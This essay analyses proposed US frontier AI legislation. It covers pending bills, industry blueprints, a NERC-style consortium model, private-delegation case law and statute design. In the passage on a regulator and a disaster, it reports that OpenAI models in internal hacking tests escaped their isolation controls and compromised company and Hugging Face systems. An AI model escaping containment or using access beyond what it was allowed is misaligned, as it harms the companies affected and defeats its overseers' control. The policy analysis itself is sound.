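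Congress has produced many proposals but no frontier AI law. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Reuters reported that senators were discussing at the time whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Senators Thune and Klobuchar were also reportedly preparing a bill, but it was still far from a deal in October (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

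Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared the three main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (4 December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and The Next Web described the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

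| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In effect since June | Classified thresholds and early government access |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill from Representative Trahan | Independent organisations check developers, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | New bill from Senator Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
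| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government sets safety standards and places evaluators inside companies |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October, with one clause due for rewriting | Unlicensed evaluators, and government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk to block a model |
| Amodei's outline | Published in November, not a bill | Mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training |

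The FRONTIER Act has changed substantially since July. Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored the original version, H.R. 9925, which would have set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte is not formally on it. The clause that Anthropic promised to rewrite would have overridden some state laws.

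The SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Such a rule would make Ball's offer of legal protection much more valuable. Ball's protection covers customers' misuse, so Congress would have to widen it to include these actions. Most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months.

None of the three bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, would let an industry consortium write binding standards. The next Congress convenes in January 2027, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), and any of the bills that have not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

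### Rules that are ready, and a text to pass

NERC had 90 measurable standards in use when Congress acted, and frontier AI has nothing comparable. In October 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which set out the practices the institute thought developers most urgently needed. The institute hoped to help establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and said it wasn't trying to mandate requirements.

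Rules on some subjects are much more mature than others, however. Companies have restricted access to valuable files for decades, and an auditor can check whether two people approved each copy. Nobody has equally settled methods for testing whether a model will deceive its developer. Congress wouldn't have to wait for all the rules to mature. When FERC made most of NERC's first standards binding, it left the others voluntary. A first AI statute could likewise make controls on model weights binding and add other subjects as the tests improve.

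The electricity industry also brought Congress a finished bill. By ARI's count, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, and Microsoft added one in December that calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, companies that host and run models, and companies that build products on those models to secure the systems they control.

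This is more support than Covino expected, but companies that agree there should be a law could still disagree about its text. They could all support "strong security" in general but disagree about who audits them and whether a federal law should override California's. NERC's text also had support from large industrial customers and publicly owned utilities. A consortium bill written by six developers would lack that breadth of support, and many of the public interest groups it would need have already rejected letting companies write the standards.

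### A regulator and a disaster

FERC and its predecessor had regulated the electricity business for about 70 years before the 2005 act. An AI regulator would have to be built from scratch or assembled from offices with different jobs. CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department, tests AI models. The NSA has the main technical role under the executive order, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the Super Intelligence Force. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Clayton and the White House science adviser asking for a comprehensive approach, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

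The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money.

A consortium would do much of the drafting for the regulator, but someone in government would still have to judge whether a draft was good enough. An agency overseeing six developers wouldn't need to be huge, but it would need people who understand both security and frontier AI, and the developers pay such people very well. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory. Without these or similar powers, the agency may have to approve whatever the consortium sends it.

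The AI industry has had serious incidents but no equivalent of the 2003 blackout. The closest may be one that OpenAI describes in a policy paper. During internal tests of hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately reduced, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI cites the incident as a reason for stronger security standards across the industry.

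That is useful evidence that a developer's internal security can fail, but it differs from the blackout in two ways that matter politically. It didn't cut off a service to 50 million people. The blackout's investigators could also compare what the utilities had done with standards the whole industry shared, whereas AI investigators mostly have each company's own promises for comparison. A theft of weights might be even less persuasive, because the developer would still have its model and customers would notice nothing.

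Congress may not need a catastrophe to act. Bills have become more detailed without one, and Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI.

### Who pays, and who can leave

The 2005 act directed FERC to let utilities recover, through transmission rates, what they prudently spent to comply with the new standards. Electricity customers therefore paid much of the bill, and utilities had less reason to oppose the law. Independent power stations that sell at market prices had no such guarantee. AI developers would have to fund compliance with their investors' money or by raising prices, in which case customers could switch to a competitor.

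Differences in developers' revenue matter much more if they have to rebuild data centres to keep out hostile states than if they only need a $1 million audit. If the rebuilding cost every developer $500 million, it would take 5 percent of a year's revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales and 50 percent at one with $1 billion. The larger company might support the rule partly because it would hurt the smaller one. Congress could reduce this problem by paying for some of the strongest protections, on the grounds that defending against foreign intelligence services is normally the government's job.

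Neither a power station in Ohio nor a data centre can move to another country to avoid American rules, but an AI developer can train its next model abroad and copy its finished weights there in hours or days. Hassabis would address this by applying the rules to any frontier model deployed in the American market, wherever it comes from. This should keep most large developers subject to the rules, because few would give up American customers.

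A law could apply a consortium's testing rules to foreign developers more easily than its security rules. An American laboratory can test a foreign model, but checking who can copy its weights means visiting a foreign data centre or trusting another government's inspectors. NERC made agreements with Canadian regulators, who had a strong interest in cooperating because their grids were connected to American ones. Britain or the EU might recognise American audits on similar terms. China probably wouldn't, and its developers could keep working under other rules even if they lost American sales.

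The exemption that Hess reported for models with published weights makes sense in a rule against theft, since anyone may download those weights. But a rule on testing should cover these models, because a developer can't recall a dangerous model after thousands of people have copied it.

### When a private body may exercise public power

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and executive power to the president, so courts have long been suspicious of laws that let private parties bind others. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. The Court objected to giving this power to private people whose interests might well conflict with their competitors'. A statute that simply made the consortium's votes binding on xAI would have the same fault.

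Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised coal law. Industry boards could propose minimum prices, but a government commission decided whether to approve, reject or change them. Courts took the case to mean that a private body may help to regulate if it remains subordinate to a public agency.

A recent dispute over horse racing shows that the constitutionality of such a law can depend on the agency's actual powers. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the act, even if it disagreed with the policy. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held this arrangement unconstitutional in 2022. Congress responded within weeks by giving the FTC power to change the authority's rules.

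In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted that amendment but still objected to enforcement, because the private authority could investigate people and bring cases against them without enough FTC control. Two other appeals courts upheld the amended law. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about a telephone subsidy fund, the Supreme Court found no improper delegation because the fund's private administrator made recommendations and the government agency made the decisions. The Court then set aside the conflicting horse racing judgments and told the lower courts to reconsider them.

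The case most relevant to Hassabis's plan arose when FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, through a fast procedure that would have put it out of business before the SEC reviewed the decision. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that this was unconstitutional, and it barred the expulsion until the SEC had a chance to review it. The ruling left most of FINRA's other powers alone. Under a mandatory version of Hassabis's plan, failing a test would have a similarly drastic effect, keeping a model out of the American market, so a public agency should be able to review the result before it takes effect.

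Section 215 holds up fairly well against these cases. FERC judges whether each standard is just, reasonable and in the public interest, which is a much fuller review than the FTC's original check for consistency. NERC's penalties take effect only after a delay during which FERC can intervene, and FERC can also enforce the standards itself. But FERC can only reject a standard or order a new one, not rewrite it, and the Fifth Circuit gave considerable weight to the FTC's lack of that power in 2022. An AI statute should avoid this risk by letting the agency rewrite the standards.

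Ball's scheme raises fewer difficulties because developers opt in, although Congress would still be letting private bodies decide who gets a legal benefit. Government-written rules avoid the problem. To bind developers that never agreed to join, a consortium would need real agency review of its rules, which would also let those developers appeal to someone other than their competitors.

### Whether developers would write weak rules

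The main political objection to the NERC model is that developers would write rules that suit themselves. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to have the government set binding standards. They wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". Covino had conceded that worries about self-policing and lax standards were valid, and had recommended strong oversight and a role for civil society.

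This worry has some support from NERC's history, since its drafts repeatedly let companies exempt themselves from requirements even though large customers and government bodies also vote on its standards. A consortium of six developers would have no such outside voters, and the same weak rule would save all six money.

Defenders of industry drafting reply that developers know their systems best. ARI accepts this, and Microsoft says governments should build on standards already emerging in industry while keeping authority over the requirements. Ball goes further and doubts that a central government regulator could adapt quickly enough. An agency that doesn't understand a data centre can easily write a rule that is expensive and useless. An agency can also correct a self-interested draft, as FERC did when it found many of those exemptions and ordered NERC to remove them. But this took years,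 and it worked because FERC had expert staff and a legal duty to examine the text.

Ball's proposal relies on competition among private bodies and includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. The PCI scanning market gives some reason to doubt this approach, because lenient vendors there may attract more customers.

Capture can also make rules too strict. Large developers might favour an expensive requirement that does little for security but keeps out new competitors. Section 215 guards against this by barring FERC from deferring to NERC on competition, and an AI statute should copy that provision.

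The fairest arrangement is for the agency to choose the level of protection and the consortium to propose how to reach it. For example, the agency might give developers a year to become able to stop an SL3 attacker, such as a crime syndicate or a corrupt employee. The consortium would then draft the rules on access, logging and outgoing data. Developers would contribute their knowledge without deciding how much risk the public should accept, and the agency could reject rules that didn't provide the required protection.

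### What the statute would need

NERC's slowest projects suggest that a deadline isn't enough if nothing happens when the drafters miss it. The AI agency needs its own power to fill the gap. A clause might read:

> If the Organization does not submit an adequate standard within 180 days of a directive, the Commission shall issue an interim standard within 60 days. The interim standard remains in force until the Commission approves a replacement.

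This would give developers a strong reason to agree on a text, because the alternative would be one they hadn't written. It would also show a court that the private body was subordinate to the agency.

The statute should limit the other stages too. For NERC's network monitoring standard, more than half of the wait was time for companies to prepare. Limits of 180 days for drafting, 60 days for review and a year for compliance would total about 20 months. That may be too short for rebuilding a data centre, but it is ample for setting up an access register or two-person approval. The agency could set a later date for a particular measure if it published its reasons. It should also define its terms in the directive so that the consortium doesn't write a standard for the wrong systems.

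Even 20 months could be too long for a sudden threat. Under ARI's blueprint, senior officials could order a temporary halt to development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A narrower order would usually be enough for a security failure. The agency might tell a developer to disconnect a compromised server or suspend all copying of the weights without stopping its other work.

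The law's coverage needs as much care as its speed. ARI would cover developers that have begun a training run of at least 10^26 computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would have the regulator review the computing threshold on a fixed schedule. Ball argues for regulating the company instead of each model, because models change constantly and rules based on their initial training missed some of the first reasoning models. His approach is better for weight security because it would cover models that a company uses internally and never releases, and the company couldn't escape regulation by dividing one large training project into several smaller ones. The strictest protections could still apply only to the company's most capable models.

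Cloud companies also hold copies of a model's weights so that they can run it for customers, and a law that covered only developers would leave the security of those copies to private contracts. Congress left a similar gap when it excluded local distribution from Section 215. OpenAI's proposal to include hosting companies would avoid this gap. The law could simply place the duty on anyone who holds unpublished weights of a covered model, including auditors and contractors.

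ARI also proposes that federal standards never fall below a level already set. This would stop developers from persuading a friendlier administration to weaken the standards, but Congress should apply it to the level of protection, not to each requirement. NERC's standards came to include requirements that did little for reliability, and an AI standard probably will too. ARI allows for this by letting technical rules change as long as the margin of safety doesn't shrink.

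Finally, the statute could resolve the antitrust problem that makes it risky for a private consortium to impose sanctions. It could expressly protect members' joint work on security standards when an agency has ordered the work and reviews the result, while leaving agreements on prices, customers or the pace of development subject to ordinary antitrust law. Members could then discuss a rival's failure to protect its model weights without having to decide among themselves whether to exclude it from the market.
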